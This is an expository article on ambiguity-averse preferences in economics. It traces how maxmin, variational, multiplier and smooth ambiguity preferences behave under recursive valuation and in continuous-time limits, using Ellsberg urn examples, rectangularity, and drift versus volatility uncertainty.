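# Continuous-time limits of ambiguity-averse preferences: from discrete robust decisions to G-expectations

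## Ambiguity-averse preferences in discrete time and what a continuous-time limit requires

In decision theory, ambiguity is uncertainty about which probability model is right. Under risk, by contrast, the decision maker knows the probabilities. Someone who prefers betting on known odds to betting on unknown odds for the same prize is ambiguity-averse. Economists model this preference in several ways, most of which start from a single choice or from choices at separate dates. Finance and control theory often use continuous time, in which quantities can change at every instant. A continuous-time limit connects the two settings by taking a preference defined period by period, shrinking the length of a period to zero, and examining what remains of the ambiguity aversion.

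As the periods get shorter, the effect of ambiguity aversion may disappear, or it may become doubt about a quantity's drift, the average direction in which it moves, or about its volatility, the size of its local fluctuations. Shige Peng's G-expectation, which applies to doubt about volatility, is the highest expected value over all models whose volatility stays in a given set. The limit depends on the preference and on how its parameters change as the periods shorten.

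### Ellsberg's two urns

Urn I holds 100 balls, black and red, in unknown proportion. Urn II holds 50 of each. A person picks a colour and an urn, draws one ball, and wins $100 if it matches the chosen colour. Machina and Siniscalchi (2013), in *Ambiguity and Ambiguity Aversion*, a survey of the field, report that people typically do not mind which colour they bet on, but prefer Urn II for either colour.

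No probability of black in Urn I fits these choices. Preferring Urn II for a bet on black means that black in Urn I has a probability below one half, and preferring it for a bet on red means the same for red, but the two probabilities must add up to one. The choices therefore conflict with Leonard Savage's axioms, the classic conditions under which a person acts as if maximising expected utility with personal probabilities. Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, regarded such behaviour as deliberate and orderly. On his account, people in ambiguous situations act as if the worst outcomes were somewhat more likely than their best estimates indicate, though they do not actually expect the worst.

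The running example is a bet that pays 1 if a ball drawn from Urn I is black and 0 if it is red. Utility is linear, so the bet's value is also its certainty equivalent, the sure amount that the decision maker values equally. In the benchmark model, which the decision maker starts from and may distrust, the probability of black is p = ½. The same bet on Urn II is worth 0.5.

### Four ways to value an ambiguous bet

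The maxmin preference, also known as multiple priors, replaces the single model by a set C of models and values a plan f at its lowest expected utility over the set:

V(f) = min { E^Q[u(f)] : Q ∈ C }

Here u is the utility function and E^Q is the expectation under the model Q. If C contains every p from 0.4 to 0.6, the bets on black and red are each worth 0.4, which is less than a bet on Urn II.

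Gilboa and Schmeidler (1989), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior*, derived this formula from axioms on choice. Two of the axioms are the most important. The first is that mixing two plans with the same constant plan does not change their ranking, which is weaker than Savage's requirement because it covers only constant plans. The second is that the decision maker likes hedging. For example, half a bet on black plus half a bet on red pays ½ whatever happens, so it is worth 0.5, although each bet alone is worth 0.4.

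A set has a hard edge: a model with p = 0.4 counts fully and one with p = 0.39 does not count at all. The variational preference, which Maccheroni, Marinacci and Rustichini proposed in 2006, softens the edge. The minimum now runs over all models, and each one carries a penalty c(Q) ≥ 0 that is zero for at least one model:

V(f) = min { E^Q[u(f)] + c(Q) : all Q }

With the penalty 2.5(p − ½)², the decision maker minimises p + 2.5(p − ½)², finds p = 0.3, and values the bet at 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4. The maxmin preference is the special case of this family in which the penalty is zero inside C and infinite outside it.

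The multiplier preference, due to Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent, who took it from robust control theory in engineering, is the variational preference with one particular penalty. The penalty is a constant θ > 0 times relative entropy, the expected log likelihood ratio of the alternative model Q to the benchmark P:

R(Q‖P) = E^Q[log(dQ/dP)]

Relative entropy is zero if Q equals P, and it grows as data become better able to tell the two apart. A large θ means strong trust in the benchmark. Hansen and Sargent, in *Risk, Ambiguity, and Misspecification*, solve the minimisation explicitly. Write m for the ratio dQ/dP. The problem is to minimise E^P[m u(f)] + θ E^P[m log m] subject to E^P[m] = 1, and the first-order condition makes log m equal to −u(f)/θ plus a constant. The worst model therefore tilts the benchmark exponentially towards outcomes with low utility. Substituting it back gives

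V(f) = −θ log E^P[exp(−u(f)/θ)]

With θ = 1 the bet on black is worth 0.380, and the worst model puts p at 0.269.

Someone who trusts the benchmark completely but is risk-averse with an exponential utility function would compute the same number from this formula. Applied to Urn II, the formula would also return 0.380, so it would not reproduce Ellsberg's pattern. To reproduce the pattern, the decision maker has to treat the odds of Urn II as beyond doubt and tilt only those of Urn I. The formula for a single benchmark does not make that distinction by itself, and the same problem arises in the continuous-time limit.

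The smooth ambiguity preference of Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005) uses no worst case. The decision maker has a prior μ over models, computes the expected utility under each model, and averages the results after applying a concave function φ:

V(f) = φ⁻¹( ∫ φ(E^Q[u(f)]) dμ(Q) )

The inverse φ⁻¹ turns the average back into a certainty equivalent. If φ is linear, the formula reduces to expected utility under the average model. In the example, if μ puts equal weight on p = 0.2 and p = 0.8, and φ(x) = −exp(−x), the bet is worth 0.456. The multiplier preference with θ = 1 uses the same exponential formula, but applies it to the outcomes 0 and 1 rather than to the expected utilities 0.2 and 0.8. Hansen and Sargent obtain the exponential case by penalising changes to the prior with relative entropy.

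Machina and Siniscalchi point out that choices among ordinary bets do not in general reveal φ and μ separately, although the separation looks attractive because φ seems to describe taste and μ belief. With a linear φ, for instance, all priors with the same average model produce the same choices.

The values change in an instructive way if the prize is only ½, so that the bet on Urn II is worth 0.25.

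| Preference | Setting | Prize 1 | Prize ½ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | p = ½ | 0.500 | 0.250 |
| Maxmin | p from 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.400 | 0.200 |
| Variational | penalty 2.5(p − ½)² | 0.400 | 0.225 |
| Multiplier | θ = 1 | 0.380 | 0.219 |
| Smooth | p = 0.2 or 0.8, φ(x) = −exp(−x) | 0.456 | 0.239 |

Halving the prize halves the maxmin discount, from 0.1 to 0.05, while the other three discounts fall to about a quarter of their original size. In a dynamic problem, the amount at stake in each period shrinks as the period gets shorter. Over many thousands of periods, a discount that falls with the square of the stake behaves very differently from one that falls in proportion to it.

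### Chaining the periods

A decision maker who faces many periods can work backwards. Suppose that a single payoff F arrives at the final date T. At T the value is simply F. One period earlier, the decision maker looks at the values that may come next and replaces them by their certainty equivalent, using one of the formulas above. Repeating this step leads back to today:

V(T) = F,  V(t) = I[V(t + Δ)]

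Here I is the one-period certainty equivalent given what the decision maker knows at date t, and Δ is the length of one period. With intermediate consumption, the recursion in *Recursive Preferences and Ambiguity Attitudes* (Marinacci, Principi and Stanca, 2026) adds the utility of current consumption to the discounted certainty equivalent of the future.

Recursive values are dynamically consistent. This means that if two plans are the same until the next date, and the first is at least as good as the second at that date whatever happens in between, then the first is at least as good today. The property holds because raising next period's values never lowers their certainty equivalent. Without it, backward induction may lead to a different plan from the one that looks best at the outset.

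For some preferences, including the multiplier preference, chaining does not change the value of a terminal payoff F, however many intermediate steps there are. The multiplier recursion is V(t) = −θ log E^P[exp(−V(t + Δ)/θ)], so exp(−V/θ) at each date is the conditional expectation of its next value. By the law of iterated expectations, today's value is −θ log E^P[exp(−F/θ)], which is also the result of applying the formula once to the whole problem.

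Under the maxmin preference, by contrast, valuing a bet recursively can change its value. Suppose a bet pays 1 if two balls drawn with replacement from Urn I have the same colour. The decision maker thinks that p lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and is the same in both draws, as it must be for a single urn. The probability of a match is p² + (1 − p)², which has a minimum of 0.5, so the bet is worth 0.5. The recursive calculation starts after the first draw. The second ball must then match the first, and the lowest probability of that is 0.4 whether the first ball was black or red. The recursive value today is therefore 0.4.

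The two calculations use different sets of models. In the backward calculation, black has probability 0.4 after a black ball and 0.6 after a red one, and no fixed composition of the urn gives both. The recursion in effect minimises over a larger set, in which the composition may change between draws.

### Rectangular sets of models

Epstein and Schneider (2003), in *Recursive multiple-priors*, worked out when the two calculations agree. Suppose the decision maker learns at date 1 whether an event A has happened. Take three models m, p and q from the set. Use m for the probability of A, p for everything that follows if A happens, and q for everything that follows if it does not:

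m(A) p(· | A) + m(not A) q(· | not A)

The set is rectangular if it contains every such combination, at this date and at all later ones. The set of fixed compositions in the matching bet is not rectangular because it does not contain the model that combines 0.4 after black with 0.6 after red.

Their theorem, in the version with a payoff only at the end, concerns a decision maker with maxmin preferences at every date and after every event. These preferences are dynamically consistent if and only if the set of models is rectangular and the decision maker updates each model by Bayes' rule. Any set can produce a recursive value, but that value equals the lowest expected utility over the original set only if the set is rectangular.

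A three-colour urn, also from Ellsberg, shows the problem with other sets. Epstein and Schneider put it into a two-period tree. The urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are blue or green. The decision maker thinks the probability of blue lies between 1/6 and 1/2. Red has probability 1/3 in every model, and green has the remaining probability. Someone draws a ball. At date 1 the decision maker learns only whether it is green, and at date 2 sees its colour.

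The decision maker can choose between two plans. The first pays 1 if the ball is blue or green, and the second pays 1 if it is red or green. Today the first plan has a known 2/3 probability of paying. The second pays unless the ball is blue, so its worst-case probability is ½. The decision maker therefore chooses the first plan.

Suppose the ball turns out not to be green. Both plans would have paid if it were green, so the choice between them matters only in this case. The first plan is now a bet on blue and the second a bet on red. Updating each model by Bayes' rule gives blue a probability between 1/3 and 3/5 and red a probability between 2/5 and 2/3. Red is now the better bet because its lowest probability is 2/5, while blue's is 1/3. A decision maker who is free to switch will drop the plan that looked better at the start. Anyone who foresaw this would have known at date 0 that they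 could not rely on themselves to carry out that plan.

Adding all the missing combinations removes the conflict but discards the only thing the decision maker knew for certain, that a third of the balls are red. In the enlarged set, the probability of green ranges from 1/6 to 1/2, and the probability of red if the ball is not green ranges independently from 2/5 to 2/3. The overall probability of red can therefore be anywhere between 1/5 and 5/9.

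| Plan | Today, original set | After "not green" | Today, rectangular set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pays on blue or green | 2/3 | 1/3 | 4/9 |
| Pays on red or green | 1/2 | 2/5 | 1/2 |

The choices at date 0 and date 1 agree in the last two columns, but only because the first plan is no longer chosen at date 0. Epstein and Schneider concede this and conclude that dynamic consistency is problematic in some settings, but they argue that it is natural in the usual models of macroeconomics and finance, where people think about what may happen in the next period. Rectangularity also depends on the order of information. If the decision maker first learned whether the ball was red, the original set would be rectangular and the enlarged one would not.

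Machina and Siniscalchi describe one alternative, proposed by Hanany and Klibanoff, in which the preference at date 1 depends on the original problem, including the prize that a green ball would have brought. The decision maker then sticks to the first plan and keeps the original set. But a recursion of the form V(t) = I[V(t + Δ)] requires valuing a plan at each date by looking only at what lies ahead, which is no longer possible under this proposal. Work on continuous-time limits therefore usually assumes rectangularity, or something like it, from the start.

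Epstein and Schneider show that any choice of one-step models, at every date and after every history, determines exactly one rectangular set. To build a model with a very short time step, one therefore only needs to specify what the decision maker doubts about the next step. Sets defined directly over the whole horizon can look natural but fail to be rectangular, such as the set of all models within a fixed relative entropy of the benchmark.

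The other families face a similar condition, which Marinacci and colleagues state in terms of certainty equivalents. Valuing the whole future at once must give the same answer as valuing it at date 1 and then taking the one-step certainty equivalent of the result. With ordinary expectations this is the law of iterated expectations, and with maxmin preferences it is rectangularity. Marinacci and colleagues also find that recursive preferences must be translation invariant if they respect monotonicity, which means that a plan that is better in every state of the world is better overall. Translation invariance means that adding a sure amount k to every outcome adds exactly k to the value. If the decision maker also likes hedging, the preference must belong to the variational family.

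That restricts the smooth preference. An exponential φ, as in the example above, is translation invariant, but the square root, another common choice, is not. Savochkin, Shklyaev and Galatenko (2022), in *Dynamic Consistency and Rectangularity for the Smooth Ambiguity Model*, give a condition similar to rectangularity under which the smooth preference can be dynamically consistent.

### From a random walk to Brownian motion

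Let a quantity X start at x. After every time step Δ it moves by bΔ + σ√Δ or by bΔ − σ√Δ, each with probability ½. Up to date T there are T/Δ steps. Their means add up to bT and their variances to σ²T, whatever Δ is. The square root is there for this reason: random steps of size Δ would average out to nothing, and steps of fixed size would produce an infinite variance. As Δ goes to zero, the path converges in distribution to

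X(t) = x + bt + σB(t)

where B is Brownian motion, a continuous random path whose increments are independent of the past and normally distributed, with variance equal to the time elapsed. The number b is the drift, the local mean per unit of time. The number σ is the volatility, the local standard deviation per square root of time. Both may vary with time and with the state, and X is then a diffusion.

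Over a short period, noise moves X much more than drift does. With b = σ = 1 and Δ = 0.0001, the drift moves X by 0.0001, while the noise typically moves it by about 0.01. Yet an observer who records the path more and more finely up to date T learns the volatility σ exactly in the limit, but not the drift b. The sum of the squared increments has T/Δ terms, each equal to about σ²Δ on average, and it tends to σ²T as Δ shrinks. This limit is the quadratic variation of the path, and it can be computed from a single path on an interval as short as one likes.

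Observing the path more frequently does not improve the estimate of the drift. The natural estimate, (X(T) − x)/T, depends only on the two ends of the path and has standard deviation σ/√T. For an asset with an annual volatility of 0.2, 25 years of data give a standard error of 0.04, or four percentage points a year, which is about as large as many of the average returns one would want to estimate.

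Relative entropy shows the same asymmetry. Hansen and Sargent write the relative entropy of a whole path as the sum of the expected relative entropies of its steps. Suppose the increments are normal and an alternative model changes the drift from b to b + σh. Each step then contributes h²Δ/2, so the T/Δ steps contribute h²T/2 in total, however short they are. If the alternative instead keeps the same drift but has 10 per cent higher volatility, each step contributes about 0.0097 regardless of Δ. Ten thousand steps then contribute about 97, and the total goes to infinity as Δ goes to zero.

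Girsanov's theorem is the exact statement for diffusions. Let P be the benchmark, with Brownian motion B as its only source of randomness, and let Q be a model that assigns positive probability to the same events as P. Then there is a process h such that B(t) minus the integral of h up to t is a Brownian motion under Q. Under Q, X has drift b + σh and the same volatility σ, so only the drift can differ from the benchmark. The relative entropy of Q with respect to P is half the expected integral of h², with the expectation taken under Q.

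Under a model with constant volatility σ, the quadratic variation over [0, T] equals σ²T with probability one. Under a model with any other constant volatility, that event has probability zero, even if the two volatilities are very close. A penalty based on relative entropy to a benchmark can therefore represent doubt about drift, but it is infinite for any model with a different volatility. Representing doubt about volatility requires dropping the assumption that all models assign probability zero to the same events as the benchmark, as Peng's G-expectation does.

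One more tool connects the random walk to the recursion. Let v be a smooth function of X. Over one short step its expected value changes by about Δ times

b v′ + ½ σ² v″

The operator that maps v to this expression is the generator of the diffusion. The first term comes from the drift, and the second comes from the squared noise, whose mean is of order Δ, as the drift is. For an ambiguity-averse decision maker, we replace the expectation with the one-step certainty equivalent I, subtract v, divide by Δ and let Δ go to zero. If a finite limit exists, it is again a generator, but usually a nonlinear one. For example, if the decision maker knows only that the drift lies between −k and k, the limit is ½ σ² v″ − k|v′|, because the worst drift is always in the direction in which v falls. Because of translation invariance, the expression depends on the derivatives of v but not on its level.

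### What counts as a limit

For each Δ, the recursion produces a value today that depends on the starting point x and the payoff F. A continuous-time limit exists if these values converge as Δ goes to zero for every payoff in a reasonable class, such as the bounded continuous functions of X(T). The limiting value V(t, x) typically solves a differential equation in which the time derivative of V plus the nonlinear generator applied to V is zero, with V equal to F at date T. Finding the generator is easier than proving convergence. Because there are T/Δ steps, an error of order Δ in each would add up to a total error that does not vanish as Δ goes to zero. A proof has to show that the error in a single step is of smaller order than Δ and that the recursion does not magnify it.

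The definition does not specify whether the decision maker's parameters (the set of models, the constant θ or the function φ) stay fixed or change as Δ shrinks. The ambiguous random walk of Epstein and Schneider shows why this choice matters. At each step the walk goes up or down, and the decision maker knows only that the probability of going up lies between (1 − κ)/2 and (1 + κ)/2. If each step has size σ√Δ, the worst mean of one step is −κσ√Δ, or a drift of −κσ/√Δ per unit of time.

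If κ stays at 0.2, the probability always runs from 0.4 to 0.6, as in the urn. With σ = 1 and ten thousand steps a year, the worst drift is then −20 a year, while the standard deviation of X over the year is about 1. As the steps get shorter, the size of the worst drift and the ambiguity aversion both grow without bound, and the decision maker will pay any price to avoid exposure to X.

If κ = k√Δ, the worst drift is −kσ at every step size Δ. Ambiguity aversion remains as a separate effect, doubt about the drift, and the decision maker still treats known odds differently from unknown ones. With k = 0.2 and the same ten thousand steps, the probability of an upward step lies between 0.499 and 0.501. In the limit, this band corresponds to a drift of 0.2 a year in either direction.

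If κ shrinks faster than √Δ, the worst drift tends to zero, ambiguity aversion vanishes, and the limit is ordinary expected utility under the benchmark. The smooth preference has this limit if φ and the prior over drifts stay fixed from one period to the next, because models with different drifts differ by an amount of order Δ within a period and the ambiguity discount is proportional to the square of that difference. This limit is degenerate, as is the exploding one, in which ambiguity aversion has an infinite effect.

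In the remaining case, ambiguity aversion becomes indistinguishable from risk aversion. The multiplier preference with a fixed θ, applied to the payoff X(T), has the limiting value x + bT − σ²T/(2θ). The discount σ²T/(2θ) is finite and positive, so the limit is not degenerate. However, someone with no doubts about the benchmark and an exponential utility function with risk aversion 1/θ would apply the same discount, and no choice among payoffs that depend on X alone could reveal which of the two preferences a person has.

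## Testing what survives when the time step shrinks

A single period is usually enough to show whether the effect of ambiguity aversion vanishes, survives or explodes as the time step Δ shrinks. The decision maker's one-period deduction for risk and ambiguity together is the expected value of V(t + Δ) under the benchmark minus the certainty equivalent I[V(t + Δ)]. The test is to divide this deduction by Δ and take the limit as Δ goes to zero. This works because there are T/Δ periods up to date T, so a deduction of cΔ per period adds up to cT, however short the periods are. A deduction of cΔ² adds up to cTΔ, which goes to zero, while a deduction of c√Δ adds up to cT/√Δ, which grows without bound.

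The power of Δ in the discount depends partly on what is at stake. In one period, noise moves X by about σ√Δ, whereas the means of X under two models with different drifts differ only by order Δ. The power also depends on how the discount responds to the stake. When the prize in the urn bet was halved, the maxmin discount also halved, while the other discounts fell to about a quarter.

| Deduction for | Proportional to the stake | Proportional to its square |
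|---|---|---|
| Noise, of size √Δ | √Δ: explodes | Δ: survives |
| Disagreement about means, of size Δ | Δ: survives | Δ²: vanishes |

Ordinary risk aversion subtracts a penalty proportional to the square of the noise, which is why it survives in continuous-time finance. The smooth preference subtracts a penalty proportional to the square of the disagreement about means. The maxmin penalty is proportional rather than squared, and its limit as the time step shrinks depends on whether the worst case in the set of models can scale with the noise or only with the drift.

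### Smooth ambiguity with fixed coefficients

Suppose that, given drift μ, the change in X over one period is normal with mean μΔ and variance σ²Δ. The decision maker does not know μ and has a normal prior with mean m and variance q. The decision maker has exponential attitudes both to risk, with coefficient of aversion γ, and to the uncertainty about μ, with coefficient α.

If μ were known, the certainty equivalent of the change would be μΔ − γσ²Δ/2. The decision maker then averages over μ after the transformation −exp(−αx). Since the prior is normal, E[exp(−αμΔ)] equals exp(−αmΔ + α²qΔ²/2), and the result is exact:

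mΔ − γσ²Δ/2 − αqΔ²/2

A decision maker with α = γ treats doubt about μ like any other risk and is ambiguity-neutral. Ambiguity aversion means α > γ and accounts for (α − γ)qΔ²/2 of the last term.

Let α = 50 and q = 0.0004, so the prior standard deviation of the yearly drift is 0.02. There is no learning, so the prior is the same in every period. For comparison, let γ = 2 and σ = 0.2.

| Periods per year | Ambiguity deduction per period | Ambiguity deduction per year | Risk deduction per year |
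|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| 12 | 0.00007 | 0.0008 | 0.04 |
| 252 (trading days) | 0.00000016 | 0.00004 | 0.04 |

The risk deduction does not depend on the length of the time step. The ambiguity deduction falls from one percentage point in the annual model to less than a hundredth of a point in the daily one, even though the decision maker's tastes and doubts are the same in both. An α calibrated to annual data therefore cannot be interpreted the same way in a daily model.

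Chaining the periods causes this. Someone who values the whole year at once, knowing that a single μ governs all of it, deducts αq/2 = 0.01 however finely the year is divided. The recursion without learning applies the same prior afresh every day, as if a new μ were drawn each day. The daily errors in the mean are then independent and average out, so their total variance over the year is 252 × q/252², or q/252. The same feature of backward calculation makes the decision maker less pessimistic here, although it made them more pessimistic in the matching bet on two balls from Urn I.

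*Aversion to ambiguity and model misspecification in dynamic stochastic environments* (Hansen and Miao, 2018) gives another explanation, which uses the fact that the exponential smooth preference is also a robust choice of prior. An opponent may shift the prior towards bad models but incurs a penalty of 1/α times the relative entropy of the shift. Lowering the mean of μ by a has a relative entropy of a²/(2q), whatever the length of the period, and reduces the next period's value by aΔ. The opponent minimises −aΔ + a²/(2αq) and chooses a = αqΔ. This shift goes to zero with Δ because lowering the mean by a given amount does less damage over a shorter period, while the penalty stays the same. With the numbers above, the worst-case drift is 0.02 below m in the annual model, 0.0017 below in the monthly one and 0.00008 below in the daily one.

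A penalty on distorting the noise itself has a different limit, because both the damage and the relative entropy are of order Δ. Hansen and Miao find that this adjustment survives but only adds to risk aversion, as in the multiplier example.

Learning does not rescue the smooth preference either. Hansen and Miao let the decision maker update the prior by Bayes' rule after every period. High growth today is now good news twice over, since it raises X and also raises the estimate of μ for the time that remains. With a horizon of one year and a posterior variance q(t), the deduction for the period that starts at t becomes

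(α/2) q(t) Δ² × [(σ² + (1 − t)q(t)) / (σ² + Δq(t))]²

The factor in brackets is the amplification from learning. With σ = 0.2 and q = 0.0004, it is at most 1.01, so learning increases the deduction by no more than about 2 per cent. With a much vaguer prior, q = 0.04, the factor at the start of the year is close to 2 for short periods, and the deduction is roughly four times as large. The deduction still contains the factor Δ², so its yearly total still goes to zero as Δ shrinks.

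In the same test, shrinking the time step does not change the effect of risk aversion. When Hansen and Miao chain a certainty equivalent with constant relative risk aversion γ over lognormal steps, the law of iterated expectations gives exactly the same value today for every step length. Economists routinely carry a value of γ from an annual model to a monthly one. This is sound, but doing the same with α is not. Hansen and Miao see little reason to hold the penalty fixed as the period changes, so they make it proportional to Δ.

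### Skiadas's theorem and the case of jumps

Skiadas (2013), in *Smooth Ambiguity Aversion toward Small Risks and Continuous-Time Recursive Utility*, proved a more general result that does not rely on the normal example's convenient functional forms. Under Brownian or Poisson uncertainty, the smooth preference's certainty equivalent is close enough to an expected-utility certainty equivalent that the two have the same continuous-time limit. The second transformation, which expresses ambiguity aversion, drops out in that limit, and the remaining preference has the form of Kreps–Porteus utility. This recursive utility replaces uncertain future utility V with u⁻¹(E[u(V)]) and combines it with current consumption through a separate function, so a person can dislike risk without being equally reluctant to shift consumption over time.

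The assumptions about the models matter here. Maccheroni, Marinacci and Ruffino (2011), in *Does Uncertainty Vanish in the Small?*, restate them for a single binary step. In the Brownian case, X moves up or down by about √Δ, and the probability of an upward move under a model labelled d is

½(1 + d√Δ)

where d takes finitely many values, some negative and some positive. If the steps have size σ√Δ, the mean of one step is dσΔ, so each model is a different drift. Its variance is σ²Δ up to a term of order Δ². The variance of the mean across models is σ²Δ² times the prior variance of d, and this is the only place where ambiguity enters to leading order. It fails the test exactly as q did.

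In the Poisson case, the probability of a jump in one period is (1 + d)Δ plus smaller terms, with d above −1. The jump does not get smaller as Δ shrinks, but it becomes rarer, so its probabilities under two models differ only by an amount of order Δ. The certainty equivalents under those models therefore also differ by order Δ. Averaging them with any smooth concave function gives a value below their ordinary mean by an amount of order Δ², so the effect of ambiguity aversion vanishes in the limit.

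Skiadas also treats divergence preferences, variational preferences in which the penalty on a model Q is

θ E^P[ψ(dQ/dP)]

for a smooth convex function ψ that is smallest at 1. Relative entropy corresponds to ψ(m) = m log m − m + 1, but there are many others, including the quadratic ψ(m) = (m − 1)²/2. (The variational penalty in the urn example was quadratic in this sense.) Skiadas reaches the analogous conclusion for them under Brownian uncertainty: the certainty equivalent is approximately that of an expected-utility maximiser. Under Poisson uncertainty this holds if and only if the divergence is relative entropy.

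A calculation with linear utility shows where the difference comes from. On a binary walk, an alternative model with a finite drift has likelihood ratios 1 + h√Δ and 1 − h√Δ in each step. Both are close to 1, so only the curvature of ψ at 1 matters, and the penalty is about θψ″(1)h²Δ/2. The drift lowers the mean by hσΔ. The worst-case h is therefore σ/(θψ″(1)), and the deduction per period is σ²Δ/(2θψ″(1)). This deduction is of order Δ, so it survives as the time step shrinks, but an expected-utility maximiser with risk aversion 1/(θψ″(1)) would make the same one. It depends on ψ only through ψ″(1), so divergences with the same curvature at 1 cannot be distinguished in the limit.

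With jumps, the likelihood ratio can stay far from 1 as the time step shrinks, so the whole shape of ψ matters. For example, if an alternative model doubles the arrival rate of jumps, the ratio in a period with a jump is 2, however short the period. Relative entropy and the quadratic penalty both have ψ″(1) = 1, so with θ = 1 they deduct the same σ²/2 a year for Brownian noise, but they value jumps differently. Suppose a loss of 1 arrives at rate λ, so that the expected loss is λ a year. Under relative entropy, the worst model multiplies the arrival rate by e, about 2.72, and the prospect is worth −1.72λ a year. Under the quadratic penalty, the worst model doubles the rate, and the prospect is worth −1.5λ a year.

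No utility function can reproduce the quadratic case. The preference is translation invariant, and a risk-averse expected-utility maximiser with translation-invariant preferences must have exponential utility. With the coefficient 1/θ that fits the Brownian deduction, exponential utility gives the jump a value of −1.72λ, which is the relative-entropy figure rather than the quadratic one. Skiadas accordingly describes the preferences based on other divergences as a new class of recursive utilities, which value Brownian and Poissonian risks differently. Whether concern about a misspecified model reduces to risk aversion therefore depends on the noise as well as the preference, and the difference between divergences disappears when the only noise is Brownian.

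### Whether the prior has to shrink

Maccheroni and colleagues dispute the reading that smooth ambiguity aversion fades simply because the stakes become small. For small gambles h added to a wealth w, with general smooth utility functions and finitely many states, they derive the expansion

C(w + h) ≈ w + E[h] − (γ/2) × average variance within models − (α/2) × variance of the mean across models

Here γ and α are the local coefficients of the two utility functions at w, and E[h] is the mean under the average model. In the normal example, the average variance is σ²Δ and the variance of the mean is qΔ². For a gamble that pays t or −t, both terms are proportional to t² if the prior over the winning probability stays fixed as t falls. If that prior is uniform between 1/3 and 2/3 in the limit, the deduction is (13γ/27 + α/54)t², and the ratio of the two terms does not change as t shrinks.

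In their analysis, the result depends on which models still have positive weight under the prior in the limit. If several models remain, risk aversion and ambiguity aversion generally matter to the same order. If a single winning probability strictly between 0 and 1 remains, only risk aversion matters. Only ambiguity aversion matters if the decision maker thinks that the urn is either all black or all red, because then no single model contains any risk. In Skiadas's Brownian case, every probability ½(1 + d√Δ) tends to ½. Maccheroni and colleagues conclude that ambiguity aversion becomes irrelevant there because the ambiguity disappears.

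This diagnosis is correct, but it resolves less than it may seem to. Their index t is not a time step, as they stress; their gambles are a sequence of separate static problems. If the same prior is applied to a random walk with steps ±σ√Δ, a model with winning probability 2/3 has a mean of σ√Δ/3 per step. With σ = 0.2 and daily steps, that is a drift of about 1.06 a year, and it grows without bound as the steps get shorter. The walk has no diffusion limit under any model in the set except the one with probability ½. The decision maker would also soon learn the probability, unless it keeps changing in ways that past data do not reveal. After 10,000 steps the observed frequency of upward moves has a standard error of 0.005, which is easily small enough to distinguish 2/3 from ½.

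Requiring each model to have a finite drift therefore makes the models' probabilities converge at the rate √Δ, so Skiadas's assumption holds. For a diffusion with an unknown drift, the effect of fixed smooth ambiguity aversion vanishes in the limit. Maccheroni and colleagues also show that under their differentiability conditions, neither attitude has a first-order effect, meaning one proportional to t. The effect of smooth ambiguity aversion with fixed coefficients can therefore vanish in the limit but cannot diverge.

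The test also suggests a repair that leaves the strength of ambiguity aversion unchanged, which is to make the deduction proportional to the disagreement about means. Suzuki (2018), in *Continuous-time smooth ambiguity preferences*, does this by exchanging the roles of the second utility function and the prior. The decision maker averages the certainty equivalents linearly but shifts prior weight towards the worse models. If the shift lowers the average drift by half a prior standard deviation, the deduction in the running example is 0.01Δ per period, or 0.01 a year whether the periods are annual, monthly or daily. The drawback is that this is a different preference, with a kink where the smooth one has none.

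### Worst cases that explode

Maxmin preferences fail the test in the opposite way if the range of probabilities stays fixed, because the worst-case mean grows without bound in size as the time step Δ shrinks. In the earlier ambiguous random walk with steps of σ√Δ, the probability of an upward step lies between ½ − η and ½ + η. The worst yearly mean is −2ησ/√Δ if η is fixed, and −κσ if η = κ√Δ/2, where κ is now a constant. The table uses σ = 0.2, with η = 0.05 in the second column and κ = 0.1 in the last two, so the two versions agree for annual steps.

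| Steps per year | Worst yearly mean, η = 0.05 | Band with η = κ√Δ/2 | Worst yearly mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.02 | 0.45 to 0.55 | −0.02 |
| 12 | −0.07 | 0.486 to 0.514 | −0.02 |
| 252 | −0.32 | 0.497 to 0.503 | −0.02 |

With η = 0.05, the worst mean in each step is always a tenth of that step's standard deviation. On a daily scale, this is a loss of about 0.0013 against typical moves of 0.0126, which does not look extreme. But the worst means all point the same way, so their sum grows in proportion to the number of steps, while the standard deviation of the total grows only with the square root of that number. After 252 steps, the accumulated worst-case loss is 1.6 standard deviations.

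The same arithmetic appears in mathematical finance under the name of risk. A coherent risk measure assigns to a position the highest expected loss over a set of models, so apart from the sign it is a maxmin preference with linear utility. Pichler and Schlotter (2020), in *Quantification of Risk in Classical Models of Finance*, chain such measures through a binomial model of a stock price. One of their examples is the mean semideviation, under which a buyer values a payoff at its mean minus β times its average shortfall below the mean. In a binomial step this amounts to replacing the upward probability p by

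p(1 − β(1 − p))

With p = ½ and β = 0.2, the tilted probability is 0.45, the lower end of the band above. Pichler and Schlotter find that the chained valuation has a proper limit if the tilted probability tends to ½, so β has to depend on the step length Δ, and replacing β with β√Δ is enough.

They turn this into a general criterion, which they call divisibility. For a family of risk measures ρ_Δ, one for each step length, it asks for two things. Applied to a normal shock W of variance 1, the measure must satisfy

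ρ_Δ(√Δ W)/Δ → s

for some finite s ≥ 0. This is the order-of-magnitude test in another notation. In addition, there must be a constant C such that ρ_Δ(Y) is at most C√Δ times the size of Y, for every Y with mean zero (its size is a p-th moment norm). The bound takes care of the errors. When one replaces a smooth function of X by its first terms over a short step, the leftover noise is smaller than √Δ, and the bound ensures that its contribution to the valuation is smaller than Δ.

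For a diffusion with drift b and volatility σ, the generator of a buyer's value v is then

b v′ + ½ σ² v″ − s|σv′|

and for a seller the last term has a plus sign. The set of models behind the risk measure may be complicated, but all that remains of it is the number s. It is a mean per unit of volatility, and Pichler and Schlotter interpret it as a Sharpe ratio, the excess return that an investor earns for each unit of volatility. They also note that aversion to risk, in this form, produces uncertainty about drift. The term is the same as the one from the scaled walk, with s in place of κ, and it leads to the models of drift ambiguity that Zengjing Chen and Larry Epstein developed in continuous time. In those models, as *Ambiguous volatility and asset pricing in continuous time* (2013) notes, all the probability measures agree on the variance of the Brownian motion.

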